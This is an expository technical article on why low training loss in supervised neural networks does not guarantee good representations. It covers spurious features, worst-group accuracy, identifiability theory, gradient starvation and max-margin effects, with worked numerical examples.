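# What Training Loss Does Not Measure: The Quality of Representations in Supervised Neural Networks

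## What a network's representation is and what its loss measures

A supervised neural network is a function that maps an input, such as a photograph, to a label, such as "cow". Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts the right labels for a collection of examples that people have already labelled. Between input and label, the network computes a series of intermediate lists of numbers. Researchers call each list a representation of the input, or its features. They care about features in their own right because engineers routinely reuse a trained network's features for another task, or use the network in places that the training photographs never covered. Both practices rely on the assumption that a network that predicts well also has good features. How safe that assumption is depends on what a measure of prediction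 covers and on what "good" means.

### Encoder, head and loss

Most classifiers divide into two parts. The encoder, φ, is everything up to the layer just before the output. It turns an input x into a vector φ(x), which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The head is the final layer, usually a matrix W with one row of weights per class, and the network as a whole computes

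f(x) = W·φ(x),

which is one score for each class. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write their models in this form, with a deep network as the encoder. Every layer has a representation of its own, but by convention the word on its own means φ(x), the last thing the network computes before its scores. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, follow that convention for the supervised networks among the 260 vision models they compare.

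Training needs a number for how bad a prediction is. A function called softmax first turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The cross-entropy loss on an example is then −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Ordinary training, whose formal name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the encoder and head that make the average cost over the n training examples as small as possible:

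minimise over φ and W: (1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

No term in this formula scores φ by itself. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that cross-entropy directly trains the last layer to make the classes linearly separable (distinguishable by a weighted sum), and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. They also warn against picturing features as a store of information. A layer can never hold more information about the input than the layer before it, yet in their experiments a linear classifier did better on deeper layers. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw computer code that holds even more information, where only the photograph would help someone recognize the danger in time to escape. The loss rewards a form of the input that one particular head can use for one particular set of labels.

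### What a held-out test establishes

To check the result, engineers shuffle their data before training and hold part of it back as an i.i.d. test set (for "independent and identically distributed"). Accuracy on this set is called in-distribution accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the random split makes the training and test sets alike, since the same process of collecting and sampling produced both. A network that has only memorised its training photographs fails this test.

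D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe passing a held-out test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 9,500 of 10,000 test photographs that nobody used to choose it. Whatever goes on inside the network, we can then be 95% confident that its accuracy on new photographs from the same distribution is within about 0.4 percentage points of 95%.

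Because the guarantee holds whatever the network's inner workings are, it can't be used to identify them. It also applies only to the encoder and head together, and it no longer holds when the data come from a different distribution, where the relevant measure is out-of-distribution accuracy. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) add in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that training and test data usually match because engineers have arranged it. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic practice dataset, were collected from different writers under different conditions, and the dataset's makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would match. This mixing discarded evidence about which features of a digit stay stable from one writer to the next.

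Of the properties an i.i.d. test does not measure, invariance, transfer, and reliance on the right features matter most for the quality of a representation.

Invariance means that the representation, or the rule relating it to the label, stays the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, a phone that recognises its owner's dog at noon should also recognise it at dusk. If all the photographs in the collection were taken around midday, the test set has no photographs taken at dusk, so a perfect test score doesn't show whether the phone can recognise the dog then.

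Transfer is the use of a trained encoder for a new task. For example, someone might use an encoder that separates cats from dogs to build an app that tells spaniels from setters. The original task doesn't require telling breeds apart, so an encoder could discard everything that distinguishes them and perform just as well on the original task. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) calls a representation sufficient for a task if it retains all the information needed to solve it, and points out that a representation sufficient for one task may omit information that another requires.

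Reliance on the right features is about which evidence a network uses to reach a correct answer. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection used in much of this research, most pictures of butterflies also show flowers, and most pictures of tench (a freshwater fish) show an angler holding the catch. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses both examples. A network that detects flowers will get most butterfly pictures right in both training and testing, but it may miss a butterfly on a brick wall. The wing pattern is a core feature, which determines the label in every setting of interest. The flowers are a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in every setting of interest. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a spurious feature and still scores well in distribution.

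Training data alone cannot show whether a feature is spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past, and that expectation has to come from a person. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset of stars and moons in which shape, the number of white pixels and position in the frame all predict the label. Test scores cannot show which of the three a network uses if the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. A small fully connected network that they trained on this dataset used position.

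### Cows and camels

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) observed a similar failure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. A commercial image-recognition service labelled a picture of a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow by the sea included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. These single pictures are only anecdotal evidence, and the paper follows them with a systematic study of wildlife-camera images.

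Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and 95% of them show the animal against its usual background. One classifier uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. Another uses only the animal's shape and makes mistakes at about the same rate on every background.

| Group | Photographs | Correct, background only | Correct, shape only |
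|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 475 (100%) | 451 (94.9%) |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0 (0%) | 24 (96%) |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 475 (100%) | 451 (94.9%) |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0 (0%) | 24 (96%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

The two classifiers have the same in-distribution accuracy. They also have the same loss if each gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer it chooses: the loss is 0.05 on each of the 950 photographs it classifies correctly and 3.0 on each of the 50 it gets wrong, an average of 0.199. A classifier that gave each answer a probability of 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.693. Using the background alone therefore reduces the loss by 71%, and in a training set with the same proportions there would be little left to gain by looking at the animal. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also observes that background colour is a very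 easy signal to use in this example, and that relying on it barely hurts the loss.

The rows of the table show a clear difference between the classifiers. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over groups defined by both label and spurious feature, is 0% for the background classifier and 94.9% for the shape classifier. If a new test set mixes the same groups in different proportions, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use this property in training in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. With equal numbers in all four groups, the background classifier's accuracy would drop to 50%, and on a set made up entirely of unusual pictures it would drop to 0%.

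Trained networks are seldom this extreme, but they can show the same gap. Sagawa and colleagues used empirical risk minimization to train a ResNet-50 on images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most landbirds on land and most waterbirds on water. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird type and background.

Worst-group accuracy has limits too. To measure it, someone has to know which spurious feature to look for and label it. The floor it sets on accuracy also holds only while the kinds of pictures within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing training methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species in the bird dataset's smallest group changed moderately.

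For representations, the main limit of worst-group accuracy is that, like ordinary accuracy, it scores W·φ(x) as a whole. The background classifier may score 0% because its encoder does not represent the animal's shape, or equally because φ(x) contains the shape but the head gives it no weight. Telling these apart requires a different head on the same encoder. A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on φ(x) while the encoder stays frozen. Its accuracy indicates, imperfectly, what a linear head can extract from those features. Fine-tuning instead continues training on the new data with every weight free to change, including the encoder's.

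### Good for which tasks

So far, "good" has meant good for recognising animals anywhere. Suppose an ecologist wanted to use the same photographs to map vegetation. An encoder that recorded only grass and sand would suit her well, while one that was perfectly invariant to background would be useless. The background would now be the core feature, and the animal would be the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this kind of reversal on the bird photographs, with the background as the label and the bird as the distraction, and got similar results.

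Researchers do not agree on what makes a representation good, and much of their disagreement is about how far the definition should depend on a task. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, noted that classification has an obvious objective, to make few mistakes, whereas representation learning has none, because a representation is meant to serve some later predictor. They were wary of invariance as a goal because it discards information and, as the ecologist example illustrates, it is often hard to know beforehand which information will matter. They advised separating as many of the underlying factors in the data (object, lighting, background) as possible and discarding as little as is practical. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* acknowledges a trade-off between generality and usefulness for specific tasks, and settles on features that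 would support any task one might reasonably expect.

Others tie the definition to a task. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) complained in a blog post that evaluation had become ad hoc, with each paper choosing its own measure. Their paper *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) rates a representation by how hard it is to learn a predictor on top of it that reaches a low loss on "a task of interest". The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues that a task-specific notion is too limited. Some of the desired properties are also vague. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) observes that non-spuriousness, for example, often has only an intuitive definition and is hard to evaluate.

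A representation's usefulness may depend on the loss as well as the task. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) keeps the data and labels fixed and changes only the loss. Suppose two kinds of sky are equally common, and rain follows one 60% of the time and the other 90%. A forecaster who only has to answer "rain" or "no rain" should answer "rain" under both, so a representation that merges them loses no accuracy. A forecaster who has to give probabilities from the merged representation can do no better than 75% for each, which raises average cross-entropy by about 0.06 nats. This increase equals the predictive information that the merged representation discarded. The paper concludes that usefulness depends on the data distribution and the loss together.

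This seems right, and it counts against any score meant to rate features without reference to a use. Such scores are attractive because they need no labels. Arputharaj and colleagues tested several against accuracy on six datasets and found that every score's reliability varied with the network's architecture and how it had been trained. They had expected some unreliability, since the scores describe only the geometry of the features and use no information about the later task.

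## Theory: why low loss leaves the representation open

The training loss depends on the encoder φ and the head W only through the product W·φ(x). Changing the encoder and then adjusting the head to cancel the effect therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Many such changes make no difference to anyone who reuses the encoder, but some make it useless for a new task.

### Rotated features

Suppose an encoder gives a photograph the features (3, 1), and the head's row for "cow" is (2, 1). The score for "cow" is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. Now turn both vectors by 90 degrees, so that the features become (−1, 3) and the row becomes (−1, 2). The score is still 7. The same holds for any rotation matrix Q applied to the features of every input, because

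(W·Q⁻¹)·(Q·φ(x)) = W·φ(x).

With a linear head, Q need not even be a rotation: any invertible matrix will do.

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated 896-entry activations from a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The squared distance between the original and rotated activations grew to about 700,000, although a matching change later in the network could compensate for the rotation. This compensation is exact in a plain network of fully connected layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, it may be only approximate, because the network can rescale each coordinate separately before the next layer uses it.

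Rotating the features does not make them less useful to a later user, because a linear probe trained on the rotated features can undo the rotation. This is true even if the probe's training penalises the sum of its squared weights, since rotating the weights leaves that sum unchanged. However, because the features can be rotated in this way, the individual numbers in φ(x) reveal little on their own.

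### Discarded features

Suppose a dataset contains eight equally common objects, one for each combination of shape (circle or square), colour (red or blue) and size (small or large). The label is the shape, and each property is coded as +1 or −1. A shape-only encoder outputs one number, the shape, while a full encoder outputs all three properties. If the head gives shape a weight of 10 and the other properties a weight of 0, the two networks produce identical scores for all eight objects. With scores of +10 and −10 for the two classes, the cross-entropy is about 0.000000002 per object, and larger shape weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

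Someone then freezes both encoders and trains a new head on each to tell red from blue. The shape-only encoder gives a red circle and a blue circle the same number, so any head must give them the same answer and will be right half the time. A head on the full encoder can reach 100% accuracy. More training examples or a larger head cannot help the shape-only encoder. No rotation or other invertible map can turn it into the full encoder either, because such a map cannot separate inputs that the encoder has merged.

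The full encoder is not the best choice for every task either. Suppose the new task is to tell whether the codes for colour and size match, so that the answer is "yes" for small red objects and large blue ones, for example. These lie at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The table shows the best accuracy a linear head can reach.

| What the encoder keeps | Shape (original task) | Colour | Whether colour and size match |
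|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Shape, colour and size | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Shape, and whether colour and size match | 100% | 50% | 100% |

*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) uses a two-variable version of this last task to prove that an encoder which preserves more about the input can still be harder to reuse. This happens because the head is linear. A more flexible head could solve the matching task from the encoder that preserves more, but it would usually need more labelled examples.

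### What a family of tasks requires

Meng and colleagues turn these observations into a general theory. They start from a specified family of future tasks, H, where each task h assigns one correct answer to every input. Two inputs are equivalent if every task in the family gives them the same answer:

x ~ x′ if and only if h(x) = h(x′) for every h in H.

Grouping equivalent inputs gives what the paper calls the task-relevant state, the coarsest description of the input that is sufficient for every task in the family. For the eight objects, the family {shape} needs two groups of four, {shape, colour} needs four groups of two, and {shape, colour, size} needs eight groups of one.

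It follows that adding tasks to a family can split groups but never merge them (the paper's refinement lemma). If the family contained every conceivable task, the encoder would have to keep all distinct inputs apart, so a useful definition of sufficiency has to leave some tasks out.

The impossibility corollary covers encoders that fall short. If a representation merges two inputs that some task in the family separates, no head can solve that task exactly on data containing both. How much accuracy this costs depends on the data. If s(x) is the merged description, the lowest possible error is

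average of [1 − max over y of P(y | s(x))],

or the chance of being wrong when always guessing the likeliest answer. For the colour task with a shape-only encoder this is 50%. If 95% of circles were red and 95% of squares blue, it would be only 5%. The shape-only encoder would then look almost adequate for recognising colour, until someone used it on objects where the association no longer held.

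Exact reuse also requires that a single rule can interpret the representation for every input. An encoder might record colour for every object but write red as +1 for some and as −1 for others. Someone who knew which convention applied to each object could recover the colour perfectly, but a head that receives only the features could not. Meng and colleagues call this requirement coordinate consistency, and they call the first requirement, that the distinction is recoverable, structural accessibility. A rotation shared by all inputs satisfies both, while a different rotation for each input can violate coordinate consistency.

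### Experiments with matched encoders

To test the theory, Meng and colleagues compared pairs of encoders that did equally well on their original task, which they call the source task. In most experiments, the source task was to judge a relation between two inputs. One encoder in each pair learned only the source task. The other also had a loss term that trained it to keep a chosen set of distinctions recoverable. They then froze both encoders and trained new heads. Their main measure, low-shot reuse, averages the new heads' accuracy over training sets with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples per category.

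On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, source performance within nine pairs of encoders differed by an average of 0.0036. The encoders trained with the extra loss were 0.1718 (about 17 percentage points) better at low-shot reuse. A separate comparison used ordinary classification as the source task, which is closer to how engineers train most supervised networks. Source accuracy was 0.7535 without the extra loss and 0.7602 with it, and the reuse gap was smaller, at 0.0768.

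These gaps show that source accuracy cannot be used to rank encoders for reuse. The experiments don't measure how widely ordinary networks differ, because the researchers deliberately trained one encoder in each pair on distinctions that the later tasks would need. That encoder's advantage also depended on how many labels the new task had. In the main controlled experiment, it was 0.1715 with few labels but 0.0241 with full supervision, where the confidence interval included zero. The plain encoders had apparently kept most of the necessary information in a form that a new head needed many examples to learn to use.

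CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into groups of five. A further experiment on this dataset varied how finely the extra loss trained the network to divide each group, from no division to separating all five classes. Source performance met the researchers' matching criterion in every run. Average reuse rose with each finer division, from 0.2670 to 0.3213 for the ResNet-18 architecture and from 0.2811 to 0.3261 for DenseNet-121.

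The extra loss could also do harm. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, every encoder scored a perfect 1.0000 on the source task. The researchers then tested the encoders on 1,004 new rules that did not depend specifically on the distinctions the extra loss protected. Low-shot reuse was 0.6410 for the plain encoders and 0.6040 for those with the extra loss, and the plain encoders scored higher in all five repetitions. With full supervision, the gap shrank to 0.0028. This result gives the strongest support for defining reuse relative to a family of tasks, because an encoder that was better in general would have scored higher here too.

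For coordinate consistency, the researchers took a frozen encoder and applied reversible changes to its features.

| Change to the features | Low-shot reuse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4096 |
| One change shared by all inputs | 0.4099 |
| Two different changes | 0.3449 |
| Four different changes | 0.2679 |
| Eight different changes | 0.1836 |
| Changes that vary from input to input | 0.0154 |

When they reversed the changes, reuse returned to 0.4096 in every case, so no information had been lost. But they had scrambled the features by hand, and the experiment gives no reason to think that training does the same. It is still a reason to be wary of measures that count only how much information a representation contains.

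### A new loss on the same data

*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* generalizes the rain forecaster example. It groups inputs that have the same best prediction under a given loss, and calls this grouping the Bayes quotient. The forecaster's two kinds of sky share a group under accuracy, which scores only yes-or-no answers, but not under cross-entropy, which scores probabilities. When a new loss requires a strictly finer grouping than the old one, a representation that keeps only what the old loss required cannot be optimal for the new loss, whatever head is used.

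The paper tests the size of this penalty on ten artificial kinds of input. Five have probabilities of being positive between 0.55 and 0.95, and the other five have the complementary probabilities, between 0.05 and 0.45. A representation that records only the more likely label gives the same accuracy as the full input, 0.75, but its cross-entropy is 0.5624, compared with 0.5040 for the full input. The difference is 0.0584, and the theory predicts 0.0585.

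The obstruction applies only to representations that keep the bare minimum, and the paper states that a low source loss does not force a network to do so. In a second experiment, the author trained an encoder for classification with its output limited to a single number with added noise. With this encoder frozen, the cross-entropy was 0.516, compared with 0.499 for a network with access to the full input and 0.562 for a representation of the likelier answer alone. Even with this limit, the encoder avoided nearly three quarters of the extra loss that comes from keeping only the likelier answer. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy, the more demanding of the two losses, so a network that fully minimised it would have to keep the class probabilities but could still discard anything irrelevant to them.

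### When the lowest loss favours the wrong feature

In the world of eight objects, both encoders achieve the same loss. Training might happen to produce the full encoder, or a mild preference for richer features could be added without worsening the fit. Training is less likely to produce the full encoder on datasets where the spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the core feature does.

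Colored MNIST is the standard example. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from handwritten digits to test invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding rules that hold across several datasets. The construction, which *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out in detail, has three steps:

1. Give the digits 0–4 the label 0 and the digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%. The flipped version is the label that the network has to predict.
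3. Choose red or green according to this final label, then swap the colour with a probability of 20% in one training set, 10% in a second training set of the same size, and 90% in the test set.

A network that recognises every digit is therefore right 75% of the time, in training and at test. *Fishr* (2021) gives 75% as the ideal score for a model. A network that predicts from colour alone is right 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, an average of 85%, but only 10% of the time at test.

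A network can also combine the two features. Their errors are independent once the label is known, so Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on the training data. When shape and colour agree, the label they indicate is correct 94% of the time. When they disagree, the label indicated by colour is correct 65% of the time, so the most likely label is always the one that colour indicates. The table assumes that the network reads the digits without error and that the two labels are equally common.

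| Features used | Training accuracy | Training cross-entropy | Test accuracy | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 0.562 | 75% | 0.562 |
| Colour only | 85% | 0.423 | 10% | 1.72 |
| Both, combined optimally | 85% | 0.354 | 10% | 1.38 |

Here the classifier that works at test time has the highest training loss of the three. Collecting more of the same training data would only confirm the advantage of colour, and choosing a model by its i.i.d. test performance would lead to the wrong one. Recognising that shape is the safer feature requires information from outside the pooled data, such as the fact that the colour association differs between the two training sets.

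The bottom row also shows that a bad prediction rule doesn't imply a bad encoder. To reach the lowest loss, a network has to encode shape as well as colour, because its confidence should depend on whether the two agree. φ(x) would then contain all the information needed for 75% test accuracy, and the fault would be in how the head weighs it.

### When cross-entropy does determine the features

Work on identifiability makes a serious theoretical case that the freedom described so far is much smaller in practice. Identifiability is the study of when data determine a model's internal quantities as well as its outputs.

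Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two networks that assign exactly the same probabilities to every label for every input. Write w for the rows of one head and w′ for the rows of the other. Dividing the probability of class a by that of class b cancels the softmax's denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

(w_a − w_b)·φ(x) = (w′_a − w′_b)·φ′(x).

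If the features have M entries, collect M such pairs of classes and stack the difference vectors as the rows of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lφ(x) = L′φ′(x). If both matrices are invertible,

φ(x) = L⁻¹L′φ′(x),

so one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other. All that remains is the harmless freedom, and both encoders are equally good for any later linear task.

The proof requires M independent differences between class vectors, where M is the number of features, and therefore at least M + 1 classes. This requirement is called the diversity condition. A language model that chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments can easily meet it. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet does not, since it has 2,048 features and only 1,000 classes. The full encoder in the eight-object example doesn't either, because its three features would require four classes and there are only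 two. The theorem also relates two learned networks only to each other, so it can hold even if both have discarded colour.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, go further and connect the features to the factors that generated the data. They assume that:

- a vector of hidden factors, z, lies behind every input, and a fixed process turns z into the input without ever giving two different vectors the same result;
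- each class has a central vector v_c, and the factors of its members cluster around it on a sphere, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is;
- there are enough classes, and their central vectors are spread widely enough;
- training reaches the global minimum of the cross-entropy.

Under these assumptions, the learned features equal the true factors up to a linear transformation. When the classes are equally common, this can be shown with Bayes' rule, which makes the true probability of class c proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), the same form as the network's softmax. A network with as many features as there are factors can match these probabilities exactly, and by the argument from ratios, φ(x) is then a linear transformation of z.

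This would explain why engineers regularly find that a linear head on an ImageNet network can solve tasks that nobody had in mind when training the network.

Reizinger and colleagues recovered the factors, up to a linear map, in simulations that met their assumptions and on a standard benchmark of images with known factors. They also found that linear probes could extract stand-ins for such factors from networks trained on ImageNet.

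Under the guarantee's assumptions, a change in any factor shifts the odds between some pair of classes, so the labels carry information about every factor. This excludes the eight-object example, where colour never shifts the odds between circle and square. The guarantee covers spurious factors as well as core ones. A network that recovered both the cow and the pasture would transfer well, but its head could still rely on the pasture.

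### Networks that almost match

Both theorems require an exact match or a global minimum, and real training reaches neither. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that a close match does not guarantee similar representations. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra cross-entropy from using one network's probabilities in place of the other's.

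In a two-dimensional example of their construction, the classes form clusters around a circle, and each class's head vector points at its own cluster. A second network has the same clusters in a different order, chosen so that no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As the head vectors get longer, both networks assign nearly all the probability to the correct class, so their output probabilities converge while their features stay the same. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related features, never rose above 0.001.

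When every input has a single label, as in most classification datasets, two networks can both have a cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different features. The loss on a photograph of a truck depends only on the probability of "truck". If that is 0.999, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.001 goes mostly to "automobile" or mostly to "horse". The identifiability proof relies on the ratios between these small probabilities.

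Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. In one network the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between their features was 0.55. This example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about good classifiers, because the features had only two dimensions and the losses were far from zero.

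The same paper also defines a stricter distance, based on how the log-probabilities of nearly all the labels vary, and proves that networks close by this distance must have similar features. Its CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be informative. On small artificial tasks, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar features, which agrees with evidence from Roeder and colleagues that representations approach linear equivalence as networks and datasets grow. Similarity between networks does not prove that their features are good, since they may all have learned the same shortcut. The features a network learns also depend on the route training takes to a low loss, which none of these theorems describes.

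## Theory: why gradient descent favours the easier feature

Many combinations of encoder and head can reach the same low loss, and the one a network learns depends on how it is trained. Nearly all networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from small weights. At each of many thousands of steps, it calculates how much a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves that weight by a proportional amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The features that reduce the loss fastest gain weight first, which affects how much the network learns about the others.

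### One step with two features

Suppose each photograph of a cow (y = +1) or a camel (y = −1) comes down to two numbers. The core feature, the animal's shape, is always 0.5y. The spurious feature, the background, is 3y in 95% of photographs and −3y in the rest. Shape is the perfect predictor, but the background is six times as large. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier trained with cross-entropy, gives each photograph the score

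score = u × (spurious feature) + v × (core feature),

where u and v are the weights to learn. The margin, m = y × score, is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss is log(1 + e^−m). Each step changes a weight by

step size × average of [r × y × feature], where r = 1/(1 + e^m).

The residual r is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. With both weights at zero, it is 0.5 for every photograph, so the first gradients (the averages in the formula) are

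- spurious: 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35
- core: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A step of size 1 sets u to 1.35 and v to 0.25. The average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.212, and the model is now right about every photograph with the usual background and wrong about all the others.

| | Usual background (95%) | Unusual background (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin after the step | 4.175 | −3.925 |
| Residual before the step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
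| Residual after the step | 0.015 | 0.981 |
| Contribution to core gradient before the step | 0.2375 | 0.0125 |
| Contribution to core gradient after the step | 0.0072 | 0.0245 |

The core gradient has dropped from 0.25 to about 0.032. Shape is still a perfect predictor in the 95% majority, but those photographs now contribute very little to the core gradient because the background already makes the model confident. Without the background feature, the model would have classified every photograph correctly after the same first step.

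Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in 2018, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed a formal theory of it in 2020. The update formula shows the mechanism in its simplest form. The same residual multiplies every feature's update, so a feature that quickly produces large margins shrinks the residual and therefore the updates for all the other features.

### Learning speed in very wide networks

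Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, extend the first-step calculation to neural networks under strong assumptions. They assume an infinitely wide network, a limit in which training behaves like fitting a linear model to fixed features (the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, regime). They also assume that the core and spurious features pass through parts of the network that share no weights, and that each part responds to a single direction in the data that stands out strongly from the noise, as in a "spiked covariance" model.

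If the signals have strengths β_c and β_s, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, the two parts start learning at speeds

core: β_c/2  spurious: β_s(2α − 1)/2.

The spurious part therefore leads whenever β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. In the cow and camel example, the strengths are the squares of the feature sizes, 9 and 0.25, which gives speeds of 4.05 and 0.125. These are the two parts of the 4.175 margin after one step. With features of these sizes, the background would lead even if it matched the label in only 52% of photographs.

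When the condition holds, the expected loss on the minority rises at first, while the loss on the majority falls. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They fed it the birds and the backgrounds separately during training, and its scores for the backgrounds settled much sooner. The theorem covers only an initial period of unspecified length. Because the features are fixed in this limit, the theorem describes how a network comes to use features but can't explain how an encoder forms them.

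### What unlimited training would do

In the two-feature example, the model relies mainly on the shortcut only at first. After the first step, the badly misclassified minority contributes more to the spurious gradient than the majority does, and the gradient turns negative (−0.10). Further steps of size 1 bring the spurious weight down to about 1, while the core weight grows by less than 0.05 per step. After about 95 steps, the core weight (shape) exceeds the spurious weight (background), and every prediction is correct. The core weight then keeps growing without limit, ever more slowly, while the spurious weight levels off at about 0.49, so its share of the total weight approaches zero.

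This is an instance of a general result that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss gradually turns towards the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Here the two kinds of photograph require

3u + 0.5v ≥ 1 and −3u + 0.5v ≥ 1.

Adding these gives v ≥ 2, so the smallest solution is v = 2 and u = 0. The proportions of the two groups don't affect this solution, so one unusual photograph would count as much as a thousand ordinary ones.

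Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a four-point example of this kind to show that the usual explanations of shortcuts are incomplete. Some explanations assume that the core feature is noisy, as in Colored MNIST, and others that it is more complex than the spurious one, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. Neither assumption holds in the example, since shape predicts the label perfectly and needs only a straight-line boundary. Yet real classifiers rely on backgrounds even when shape fully determines the label. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of imbalance, or skew, that a spurious correlation creates in the data.

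Statistical skew matters when training stops after a finite time. The more unequal the group sizes, the longer gradient descent takes to reduce the model's reliance on the spurious feature. In the two-feature example, where the minority is 5% of the photographs, shape needs 95 steps to outweigh background. If the minority were 0.1%, it would need more than 8,000.

### Memorising the exceptions

Geometric skew changes the maximum-margin solution itself, so longer training cannot remove it. The skew arises because real photographs contain far more than two features, including many details that appear in only one picture.

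Suppose there are 100 training photographs, 95 with the usual background and five without, and each has a private feature of size 4 that no other photograph shares. Using shape alone still works, and the sum of squared weights is 4, as before. But the maximum-margin solution now has a sum of 0.97. This solution gives the background a weight of 0.22, shape 0.48, each majority photograph's private feature about 0.02 and each minority photograph's private feature about 0.36. All 100 photographs then have a margin of exactly 1.

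The details unique to a new photograph have no trained weight, so only shape and background affect its classification. The margin is 0.91 on the usual background and −0.43 on the unusual one, so the model will misclassify every new photograph with the unusual background. It has effectively learned the background as a rule and memorised the exceptions, which was easier because there were only five of them.

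Nagarajan and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a linear classifier trained on random nonlinear features of handwritten digits, plus one spurious coordinate. The digit features alone could separate the training data. They varied how often the spurious coordinate matched the label in training, from half the time to always, and reversed the match at test time. The maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as the training correlation rose. They also proved that, within their class of easy tasks, linear models ignore the spurious feature if neither skew is present.

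In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested the role of spare capacity by increasing the size of their models until they could fit every training example. They also gave minority examples extra weight in the loss, because without it models of any size did badly on the worst group.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% at test. The largest networks had zero training error and lower average test error, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%.

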